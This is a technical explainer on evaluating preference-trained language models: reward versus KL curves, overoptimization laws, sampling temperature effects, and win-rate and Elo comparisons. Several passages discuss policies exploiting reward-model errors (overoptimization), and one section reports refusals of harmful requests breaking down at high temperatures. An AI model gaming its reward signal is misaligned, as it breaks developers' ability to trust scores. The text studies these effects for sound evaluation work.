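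Comparing methods at a single KL divergence can be a poor choice, since one method may score higher than another at 4 nats and lower at 10. Researchers therefore often plot reward against KL divergence across a range, using runs with different values of β or checkpoints from one run. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, describe such curves, with either reward or win rate on the vertical axis, as the usual way to compare methods. By the standard in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024), a method is preferable if its curve lies above the others. When curves cross, the choice depends on how much KL divergence the developer will accept.

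*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared a new method with PPO by varying the penalty coefficient and plotting each run's final reward-model score against its KL divergence, using prompts that were not in the training data. The two methods' curves were very similar on both datasets, and most of the differences looked like noise.

When runs are compared on a plot of reward against KL divergence, the horizontal axis has to show the same quantity for every run. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that its method, DAR, gets higher rewards at lower KL than competing methods on three datasets. But DAR penalizes movement from both the starting policy and the current policy, and for DAR the paper plots a weighted mix of the two divergences. A policy is usually closer to its recent version than to the starting policy, so the mix may be smaller than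 DAR's divergence from the starting policy alone. That would explain part of DAR's advantage on the plot.

The result can depend on which scorer is plotted on the vertical axis. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on math problems and found that a larger β reached the same training reward at a lower KL. Gao and colleagues also found that a penalty raised the training scorer's score at a given KL, but it produced no measurable improvement in their held-out "gold" score. In that experiment the penalty worked like early stopping, because the policy followed the same gold-score curve but stopped earlier along it.

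The gold curve suggests that the extra points came from exploiting the reward model. Someone who plotted only the training scorer's curve would have concluded that the penalty helped. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. The math result may differ because its reward checked answers against the correct ones, which leaves less to exploit.

Comparing runs at the same number of steps doesn't control for how far each policy has moved. In Raychev and colleagues' β sweep, runs of equal length had moved very different distances. An early ranking also may not last. Wang and colleagues ranked their edited reward models by how much each increased the gap between the training scorer's score and a gold score. Their forecast had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ranking over the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the ranking had reversed. In exploratory analyses,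 the reversal followed the extra distance that the policies had moved.

### What equal KL can hide

KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed from the reference policy, but not what changed. If a prompt has one helpful response and one flattering response that are equally likely under the reference policy, shifting probability from the helpful response to the flattering one gives the same KL as shifting the same amount the other way.

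Averaging KL divergence over prompts can also hide a large change on a small share of them. Suppose the reference policy complies with a certain kind of dangerous request one time in 1,000, and the new policy always complies. The KL divergence on those prompts is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If they make up 1% of the evaluation, they add only 0.07 nats to the average. A run that slightly changed its tone on every prompt could have the same average. Gao and colleagues note more generally that some changes increase KL without affecting any score, and that a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially.

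A stronger penalty doesn't necessarily make the policy change in better ways either. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that response length predicted implicit reward better in smaller models and in runs that stayed closer to the reference policy. They suggest that models rely more on simple features such as length when they have little capacity or are kept close to the reference policy.

### KL under best-of-n and reinforcement learning

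Best-of-n sampling improves responses without training. The reference policy writes n responses, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Papers usually calculate the resulting KL divergence as

log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula gives only an upper limit on the KL divergence. With two equally likely responses, best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n samples are the worse one, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. At n = 3 the better response appears 87.5% of the time, about as often as under the optimal policy for β = 0.5. The true KL divergence is 0.32 nats, but the formula gives 0.43. At n = 16 the formula gives 1.84 nats, although the true value cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69.

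The formula is accurate when the same response rarely appears twice among the n samples, which is often true of long, open-ended answers. It is inaccurate for short answers or for a policy that nearly always gives the same answer, and it then places the best-of-n curve too far to the right.

Even when KL is computed correctly, equal KL doesn't mean equal optimization under reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same point in optimization, both while the gold score was rising and after it began to fall. Best-of-n chooses among responses sampled from the reference policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

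Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize. When they plotted the gold score against the score from the reward model being optimized, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. This comparison requires both methods to use the same reward model.

### The overoptimization laws of Gao and colleagues

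In 2022, the same team looked for a formula that predicts the gold score from the KL divergence. They used the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL, as the distance, and set the starting policy's gold score to 0. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(a − b·log d).

Here a sets how fast the score rises at first, and b sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. (The paper calls these coefficients α and β, but its β is not the regularization strength.) If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, and the gain falls to zero at 16 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls more slowly. Its formula fails near the start of training, where the slope is infinite.

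The team fitted the best-of-n formula to values of n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it predicted the results well for n up to 60,000, about 10 nats. In the main experiment, they kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied the size of the reward model. The coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size, so the team could predict the peak gold score for other sizes. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was the same for every reward model and only b changed.

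A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold score and gained less from training. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between the training scorer's score and the gold score was almost the same. These results give some support for comparing policies of different sizes at matched KL, though they cover only two sizes.

Each of these laws describes a single optimization method, and only one of the reinforcement learning experiments used a KL penalty. The coefficients also depend on the reward model, so a KL divergence that is safe with one reward model may be far past the peak with another.

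### The same pattern without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that win rates rise and fall in the same way with DPO, IPO and SLiC, three losses that train a policy directly on preference pairs. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin on a correct pair grows. IPO pushes every margin toward a fixed target of 1, and SLiC stops pushing once the margin reaches 1.

The team trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset for 256 posts. With that many comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences in win rate between neighboring values of β may be noise.

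Runs with a weak penalty often did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse while their KL kept growing. Comparing such runs only at the end of training would underrate them.

At the same β, IPO usually moved the policy less than DPO or SLiC did, and the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further than the larger ones and had lower win rates. So β isn't a consistent measure of how far the policy moves when losses or model sizes differ, even if the preference data are the same.

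Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in √KL, which they found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data support a rise and a fall in win rate, but we can't determine from them which formula is right.

Implicit-reward accuracy and training loss were both poor predictors of where a run was on this curve. With DPO and SLiC, implicit-reward accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among models of the same size, there was no visible relationship.

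One reason is that DPO can move probability to responses outside the data without changing the loss. An example in the paper has three possible responses. The first two are equally likely under the reference policy, and each was preferred to the other once in the data. A policy that gives each of them 50% has the lowest possible loss, and so does one that gives almost all the probability to the third.

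### How the amount of preference data changes the budget

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data, but found no clean law for it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models were barely better than chance. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a law that includes both the number of comparisons M and the KL budget K:

best achievable gain ∝ √(min{K, log(pM)}).

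The factor p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and represents how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. While K is below log(pM), the gain grows with √K, as in Gao's laws. Beyond that point, the data can't support any further gain, and more optimization mostly risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

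A larger useful budget therefore requires many more comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, and multiplying it by 500 adds 6.2 nats. If p were 1, a reward model trained on 600 comparisons would support about 6.4 nats, and one trained on 300,000 would support about 12.6. Comparing two such runs at 10 nats would put the first well past its useful budget and leave the second within it. Matching KL is then not neutral, and comparing each run's best held-out score would be fairer.

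To test the law, the team trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses, applied best-of-n with many values of n, and recorded the highest gold score. With the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, so this setting doesn't distinguish it from √(log M). With the larger reward models and noiseless labels, √(log M) fit better than log M.

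The law also fitted well, though slightly less closely, with noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold scores. It still held when the team reweighted the sampled responses by exp(r/β), which approximates the optimal policy, instead of using best-of-n.

These results support the predicted growth in the peak score more directly than they support the recommended budget. The team didn't measure p, so the law predicts how the budget should grow but not its value for a particular dataset. The largest n corresponds to only about 8 nats, below the 12.6-nat budget the formula would give for the largest dataset if p were 1. Because neither method updates a policy's weights, the experiments also don't show how much KL a reinforcement learning run should use. A developer would still have to find that amount by scoring checkpoints with a held-out scorer.

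## How does sampling temperature change the comparison?

Scoring a policy requires sampling responses from it, and the temperature affects which responses it produces. A mean score or win rate therefore depends on both the policy and its decoding settings (the temperature and any other rules for choosing each token). Changing these settings can reverse the ranking of two checkpoints, even with the same prompts and scorer.

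### One policy at several temperatures

If we could apply temperature to whole responses, sampling at temperature T would raise each response's probability to the power 1/T:

π_T(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)^(1/T).

The sign ∝ means we then rescale the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the formula squares each probability, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. As T approaches 0, only the most likely response remains, and choosing it is called greedy decoding.

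Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards of 2, 3 and 0. Checkpoint A gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and checkpoint B gives them 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. Their mean rewards are:

| Temperature | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.92 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 1.94 |
| 0.2 | 2.35 | 2.36 |
| 0 (greedy) | 2.00 | 3.00 |

At temperature 1, A leads because it produces the worthless response half as often. Under greedy decoding, A always gives the response worth 2 and B always gives the one worth 3, so B leads. A's win rate changes even more, falling from 55% at temperature 1 to zero under greedy decoding if the judge always prefers the higher reward and splits ties evenly.

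Both results are correct. The score at temperature 1 averages over everything the policy might write, while the greedy score depends only on its top response. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) describes a lower temperature as "a different generation policy, not a cheaper way to evaluate the same one".

Real decoders apply temperature to one token at a time. The model gives each possible next token v a number z_v, called a logit, and the decoder picks that token with probability

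exp(z_v/T) / Σ exp(z_u/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens u, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) sets out. This can give a different result from the formula for whole responses. Suppose a policy starts with "Yes" 60% of the time, followed by one of three equally likely endings, and with "No" 40% of the time, always followed by the same ending. The "No" response is the most likely single response, at 40% against 20% for each of the others. At T = 0.5, the whole-response formula raises its probability to 57%, but token-by-token sampling lowers it to 31%.

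### Why sharper policies react less to temperature

Training often sharpens a policy, meaning that it concentrates probability on fewer responses. Lowering the temperature has less effect on a policy that is already sharp. With two possible responses, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises a 60% response to about 69%, but raises a 99% response by less than 1 point.

Using the same temperature for both runs can still favor one of them. Suppose training only squared each response's probability and rescaled. Sampling the trained policy at temperature 1 would then be the same as sampling the reference policy at 0.5. If more likely responses are usually better, the trained policy would score higher at temperature 1, even though both policies would give identical responses under greedy decoding.

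Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, measured how much this matters in practice. Fan trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems with 150 steps of GRPO, and sampled 16 answers to each problem in a 500-problem test:

| | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 | Accuracy at temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8% | 51.5% |
| After training | 51.4% | 55.7% |
| Gain | 12.6 points | 4.2 points |

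Lowering the untrained model's temperature to 0.6 raised its accuracy about as much as the training did at temperature 1. When Fan scored only the most common of the 16 answers at 0.6, instead of each one, the trained model was slightly less accurate than the untrained model (66.8% versus 68.0%). For this small model, most of the gain at temperature 1 seems to have come from sharpening.

Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, found a similar pattern without reinforcement learning. They trained models on worked solutions, with and without a penalty that makes the model more certain about each token. On grade-school math problems, the best penalty raised accuracy by 9.0 points under greedy decoding (from 49.1% to 58.2%) and by 19.0 points at temperature 0.8 (from 38.3% to 57.3%).

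The larger gain has two possible explanations. The penalty may have taken probability away from wrong answers that greedy decoding never outputs, which would be a real improvement for anyone who samples from the model. Or it may have acted like a lower temperature. Dhanakshirur and colleagues point out that sampling at one fixed temperature can't distinguish between these explanations, so they used greedy scores for their main results. Lowering the temperature only rescales the logits, which doesn't change the most likely token, so it can't raise greedy scores by itself.

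Sampling temperature can also affect which training settings look best. On a harder math test, a penalty of 1 scored 1.8 points higher than a penalty of 2 under greedy decoding, but 1.7 points lower at temperature 0.8. With only three seeds per setting, noise could explain the reversal.

Fan notes that reasoning models often get stuck in loops or reach the length limit under greedy decoding. In one run with a math-specialized model, greedy accuracy rose from 9.4% to 63.4% in 25 steps, mostly because the model stopped repeating the problem. Someone who saw only those two scores might mistake the increase for a large gain in mathematical ability.

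### Training rollouts and evaluation

In reinforcement learning, the reward curve in the training log shows the average score of the rollouts, which are the responses the policy generates during training. Developers choose the rollout temperature to help the policy learn. GRPO, for example, gets no signal from the rewards when every response in a group receives the same reward, so the rollouts need some variety. The best temperature for training may differ from the one used when the model is deployed.

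A raw training-reward curve measures the policy at the rollout temperature while training makes the policy sharper. The curve therefore combines improvement that would remain at the evaluation temperature with improvement that a lower temperature would have given without training. In Fan's experiment, the gain measured at temperature 1 is three times as large as the gain measured at 0.6.

Curves from runs with different rollout temperatures start at different heights. On Fan's test problems, the same untrained model would start at 39% in a run that samples at 1.0 and at 52% in one that samples at 0.6. If a developer lowers the rollout temperature halfway through a run, the curve can jump without any change in the policy. To compare such runs, the developer has to sample new responses from saved checkpoints, with evaluation settings chosen separately from the rollout settings.

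### The temperature sweep in the original DPO paper

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used DPO and the reinforcement learning method PPO to train the same model to summarize Reddit posts. They sampled summaries at temperatures from 0 to 1 and had GPT-4 compare them with summaries written by people. Both methods did best at or near temperature 0. At temperature 0, DPO's summaries won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO's won 57%.

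At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base model, GPT-J, which had no training on summaries, while DPO's win rate was much more stable. DPO's advantage therefore depended heavily on the temperature. Testing only at temperature 1 would have made PPO look much worse than it was at its best temperature.

The team also asked people to compare three sets of summaries with PPO's greedy summaries:

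| Summaries | Temperature | Preferred to PPO's greedy summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.25 | 58% |
| Supervised model, before preference training | 0.25 | 43% |
| PPO | 1.0 | 17% |

The last row compares a policy with itself, so the temperature explains the whole difference. Someone who compared the supervised model at temperature 0.25 with PPO at 1.0 would probably conclude that PPO made the summaries worse, even though people preferred PPO's greedy summaries to the supervised model's.

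The test on news articles, which were not in either method's training data, covered only temperatures 0 and 0.25. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries at temperature 0 and 31% at 0.25, while PPO won 26% and 23%, so DPO ranked higher at both. These results come from one PPO implementation on an old model, so they don't show that PPO is always more sensitive to temperature.

### A common setting, the deployed setting or a sweep

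Sampling every policy at the same temperature shows how the policies differ at that temperature. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) tests 18 models at temperature 0 on harmful requests in Bengali. It cites earlier work in which changing only the decoding settings moved open models' safety rates from near zero to over 95% on the same prompts.

Temperature 0 doesn't remove all the noise, though. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that two greedy runs of the same checkpoint gave identical responses only 63% of the time on one safety test and 55% on another. On the first test, 3.0% of responses were unsafe in one run and 3.9% in the other. On the second, the shares were 4.8% and 5.4%.

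Comparing models at the same temperature can also hide a weakness. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked models whether scientific tables supported various claims. Some false claims had an obvious error, such as a wrong number. Others were right in their most prominent part but wrong in a less noticeable one. At temperature 0, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) rejected 86.5% of the obvious errors but only 27% of the subtle ones, a gap of 59.5 points. At temperature 1.0, the gap was 0.

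The small model probably did not get better at checking claims at temperature 1.0. Liu and colleagues think the extra randomness sometimes made it reject a false claim by accident. A model that answered entirely at random would also have no gap. They chose 0.6 for their main Qwen3 tests because accuracy on the subtle errors was stable at that setting and rose steadily with model size. But they tested commercial models at temperature 1, so gap sizes may not be comparable between the two groups.

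Testing each model at its deployed setting shows what users will get, but not whether a difference comes from training or decoding. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), language models played patients filling in a depression questionnaire. With the providers' default settings, repeated runs of the same case produced different severity categories 31.7% of the time, compared with 13.1% at temperature 0. Yet each model ranked the twelve patient groups in much the same order under both settings, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.98. Here the choice of setting mattered much more for predicting one user's experience than for ranking the groups.

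Testing each model at several temperatures shows whether the ranking depends on temperature and how well each model does at its best setting. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government AI safety institutes and other public bodies from several countries tested two open models as agents on 119 hacking exercises. They tried temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15, with ten attempts per exercise. Model E did best at around 0.85 to 1.0 and model F at 0.55, so testing both at 0.55 would have shown F at its best but not E.

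The two models also differed in which tokens they could sample. At each step, F was limited to the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of 64. E had no such limits. Seah and colleagues think this explains why F was less sensitive to temperature, though they didn't test it. (Their closing list of findings swaps the two models.) The margins of error were wide, so the exact peaks are uncertain. They recommend choosing each model's settings with a quick sweep on a few representative tasks before the full test.

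As with a run's best checkpoint, testers should choose the temperature on one set of tasks and report the score on another.

Temperature sometimes hardly matters. *QuantEval* (2026) tested three models on finance questions at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, and their accuracy on factual questions changed by at most 0.6 points. When the models wrote trading programs, the share of programs that ran changed by at most 1.7 points, far less than the gap between the open and commercial models. The paper still advises against ranking the commercial models that were nearly tied.

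### Refusals at high temperature

High temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely and never rule any out. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a 3% chance that each token is implausible. A 500-token response will then almost certainly contain at least one implausible token, and the model builds on it in the rest of the text. If a model would normally refuse a request, one unusual token near the start of the response can lead it to answer or produce nonsense instead.

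*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tested one 7-billion-parameter model and found that its unsafe rates changed little up to temperature 1.0, ranging from 3.0% to 4.1% on one set of prompts and from 5.2% to 6.4% on another. At 1.3, the rates rose to 8.3% and 14.1%. At 1.6, a second scorer for the first set found that the model fulfilled none of the requests, but this isn't evidence of safety because the model was producing broken text.

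Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven models on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. They first found which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten responses to each at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Three other models judged the responses by majority vote, and a separate check caught incoherent text. At temperature 2.0, an average of 91.9% of the responses to these prompts were still refusals, ranging from 84.0% to 97.9% across models and test sets.

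The order of two models also changed. The table shows the share of responses that were still refusals:

| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B, temperature 1.0 | Gemma-4-12B, temperature 1.0 | Llama-3.1-8B, temperature 2.0 | Gemma-4-12B, temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 99.7% | 99.3% | 92.0% | 97.9% |
| XSTest | 99.1% | 98.5% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| WildJailbreak | 98.5% | 97.3% | 92.1% | 94.9% |

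Llama was slightly ahead of Gemma on all three sets at temperatures 1.0 and 1.5, and behind on all three at 2.0. The leads at 1.0 are about 1 point or less, so the better evidence is that Llama's refusals fell much more than Gemma's.

Not every lost refusal was a harmful answer, because incoherent responses also counted as lost refusals and some prompts were harmless and should have been answered. The models also used different rules for excluding unlikely tokens. Howard and colleagues kept the default rules for six models but changed Llama's, because 99.97% of its responses at temperature 2.0 were incoherent under its default rule in a pilot test.

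Each model's percentage also covers only the prompts it refused under greedy decoding. A model that refused just ten harmful prompts, and kept refusing them at every temperature, would score 100%.

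## When can win rates and Elo ratings be compared?

A win rate belongs to one particular comparison. If a developer repeats the comparison with another opponent or another judge, the same policy can get a very different number. Besides the policy, a win rate depends on:

- the opponent, including the opponent's own prompt and sampling settings;
- the judge, and the instructions the judge follows (in its Constitutional AI experiments, Anthropic asked raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, an instruction it had not given earlier raters);
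- the prompts, since a policy can beat an opponent at coding and lose to it at writing;
- the treatment of ties. A model with 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses has a win rate of 60% if a tie counts as half a win, 67% if the evaluator drops ties, and 40% if only wins count;
- the order of the responses. If two models are equally good but the judge picks the first response 70% of the time, the model that always comes first wins 70%;
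- the decoding settings. *RainbowPO* (2024) held these fixed by sampling every model at temperature 0.7, and only from the most likely tokens that together made up 10% of the probability.

### The opponent's strength

If the Bradley–Terry model holds between whole models, we can calculate how a policy's win rate changes with its opponent. A policy that wins 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, so its log odds are 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). Against an opponent that is stronger by one logit (one unit of log odds, or about 174 Elo points), its log odds fall to 0.39 and its win rate to about 60%.

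The differences between policies change too:

| Win rate against the first opponent | Win rate against one that is 174 Elo points stronger |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 77% |

Two policies with win rates of 80% and 90% against the first opponent are 17 percentage points apart against the second. Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% takes 70 Elo points, from 80% to 90% takes 141, and from 85% to 95% takes 210. So we can infer little about the gain in strength from a ten-point gain in win rate unless the paper also gives the starting win rate.

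An opponent of similar strength also gives a more precise Elo estimate. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. One entry has a win rate of 95.3% with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, while a model at 50% would have a standard error of about 1.8. But when converted to Elo, the error is about 27 points for the model at 95.3% and about 12 for the model at 50%.

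### Fitting Elo ratings

Chess federations update ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K · (result − predicted win probability),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. Take two models, both rated 1000, that each win one of two games, with K = 32. The winner of the first game rises to 1016 and the loser drops to 984. The second game then counts as a small upset, so its winner gains 17 points and finishes 3 points ahead, although the two models have identical records.

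This makes sense for chess players, who improve or decline, but not for a model that stays the same. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the group that then ran the site, announced a switch to fitting all the votes at once and reported much more stable ratings. The fit chooses a strength b for each model to maximize

Σ W_ij · log σ(b_i − b_j),

where W_ij is the number of times model i beat model j. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) points out that this is an ordinary logistic regression. Multiplying the strengths by 174 converts them to Elo points.

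Here is a fit to three models, first without and then with the games between A and C:

| Pairing | Record | Fit to the first two records | Fit to all three records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75 wins in 100 | 75% | 70% |
| B against C | 60 wins in 100 | 60% | 55% |
| A against C | 70 wins in 100 | 82% | 75% |

Elo ratings can fit the first two records exactly. The third record is lower than those two imply, so no ratings can fit all three exactly. Including it in the fit reduces A's lead over B from 191 Elo points to 150, although A and B played no new games. An Elo rating depends on every contestant in the fit, including ones a reader may not care about.

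### Joining two sets of ratings

The constant in an Elo rating is arbitrary, so we can't join two leaderboards that have no models in common. If one contains models A and B and the other contains C and D, with no games between the two groups, we can't determine from the data whether A is better than C.

If a model appears on both leaderboards, we can use its two ratings to calculate the shift between them. If it has 1200 points on the first and 1350 on the second, we subtract 150 from every rating on the second. With two shared models, we can also check whether a single shift is enough. If the models are 50 points apart on one leaderboard and 120 on the other, and noise can't explain the difference, no single shift can align the ratings.

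Elo gaps can easily change with the judge, even when the ranking doesn't. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had three language models judge the same five models against the same baseline. All three judges ranked the five in the same order. But if we convert the win rates to Elo, Mistral Large's lead over an older version of GPT-4 is 20 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 73 with Claude 3 Opus, and 82 with Mistral Large itself. For the same reason, we can't subtract one judge's ratings from another's in Raychev and colleagues' results, where the ratings were fitted separately for each judge.

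Even on one leaderboard, scores from different periods may not be comparable. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* keeps an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points in every fit, and describes the scores as comparable across periods. This fixes the arbitrary constant added to every score, but if voters came to rate Mixtral's answers 50 points lower relative to all the others, every other model would gain 50 points without changing.

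The voting conditions had also changed. Visitors could now continue a conversation with two new models after voting, and about 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Including these votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fell less between the first and second rounds when the previous answer also came from a Gemini model, so part of the drop probably came from continuing another model's conversation.

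In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. The prompts in these chats were longer and harder, and voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry fit. These terms can correct for the average bias, but not for the change in the mix of prompts.

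Retired models are also harder to compare with new ones, because they get no new votes and the comparison relies on intermediate opponents and older votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena had removed many models without notifying their providers, and that such removals made the rankings less reliable.

### When preferences go in circles

Elo ratings represent each model with a single number. This works only if preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

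*TAME* (2026), which studies systems that improve themselves in steps, gives an example that could occur in a training run. Three versions of a model have these scores in three categories:

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Category 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Category 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Versions A, B and C have the same average score, but B beats A in two of the three categories, C beats B in two, and A beats C in two. A developer who accepts any version that beats the previous one in most categories could record three improvements in a row and end up back at A.

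Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether model judges' preferences are transitive. GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers of 20 models to AlpacaEval's instructions, seeing each pair in both orders. The team made 20 rankings, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models had the same position in every ranking. On average, 61% of the models had the same position in two rankings.

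In one case, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% against the other. GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same win rate for GPT-4 Turbo, which actually won 72%. The two GPT models therefore tie when GPT-4o is the baseline, but GPT-4 Turbo leads by 4 points against Claude 3 Opus. Each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so some of this lead could be noise.

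A result like this doesn't require an inconsistent judge. It can occur even if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly on each kind of prompt:

| | Coding | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| B beats C | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A beats C | 96% | 25% | 61% |

From the averages alone, we would expect A to beat C 75% of the time. Separate ratings for coding and writing would have predicted both results correctly.

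Xu and colleagues found no full cycles between models when the judge compared each pair of answers twice in each order. A cycle appeared only when they used a single verdict with the answers in random order: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. So changing the baseline mostly affects the order of models that are close together and is unlikely to reverse a large lead.

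On single instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive 4.0% to 8.5% of the time, with the highest rate for three closely matched models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%. But these figures treat close verdicts as ties, so a judge violates transitivity if it rates A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. When close verdicts no longer counted as ties, both judges' rates fell below 3%.

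Most of the remaining problem seems to come from response order. For the closely matched models, 67 of GPT-4 Turbo's 68 violations were on instructions where swapping the answers changed at least one verdict. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) kept only the cases where a judge chose the same winner in both orders for all three pairs, and at most 1.7% of them were cycles. That rate does not cover the many cases excluded because of order bias.

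Newer judges aren't always more consistent. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Asking a judge to reason first may not help either. In the test with closely matched models, reasoning first made GPT-4 Turbo less sensitive to order but raised its violations from 68 to 153.

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every pair of models in a round-robin tournament and combining the results with a Bradley–Terry fit. The ranking then doesn't depend on a single opponent. However, the fit still gives each model one number, so it averages over any cycles (such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A) instead of removing them.

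They compared the tournament with a single baseline by measuring how well each ranking matched Chatbot Arena's for the same 20 models:

| | Single baseline | Round-robin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rates | 81.4% | 85.4% |
| Length-controlled win rates | 95.0% | 96.4% |

Correcting for answer length raised the rank correlation with the Arena ranking much more than adding opponents did. However, that Arena ranking was also corrected for style, which favors the length-controlled results.

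In a full tournament, adding a model to a leaderboard of 100 requires 100 new pairings. The team's alternative gives the new model a random first opponent, estimates its strength, and then repeatedly matches it with the closest-rated model it hasn't been paired with. This takes about 7 pairings and produced almost the same correlation with Arena as the full tournament.

### AlpacaEval's change of baseline

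On January 3, 2024, AlpacaEval replaced its baseline, an older OpenAI model called text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 Turbo. It also replaced the judge, and the new one gave a probability of preferring each answer instead of a simple choice. On March 12, length-controlled win rates became the default. Two models' scores show the effect:

| Model | Old baseline and judge | New baseline and judge | New, length-controlled |
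|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% | 38.1% |
| Alpaca 7B | 26.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% |

These numbers differ because the baseline, the judge and the length correction changed, not because of training. Plotting them as one series would misleadingly show GPT-4's performance drop sharply and then partly recover.

A stronger opponent should lower every model's log odds of winning by the same amount, so we might try to use that shift to convert scores from the old series to the new one. GPT-4's win rate fell from 95.3% to 23.6%, a shift of 4.2 logits. The same shift would give Alpaca 7B a win rate of about 0.5%, but its actual win rate was 2.6%. The new judge may explain the difference, and so may averaging over different kinds of instructions, as in the coding and writing example. Either way, one shared model isn't enough to convert the old scores.

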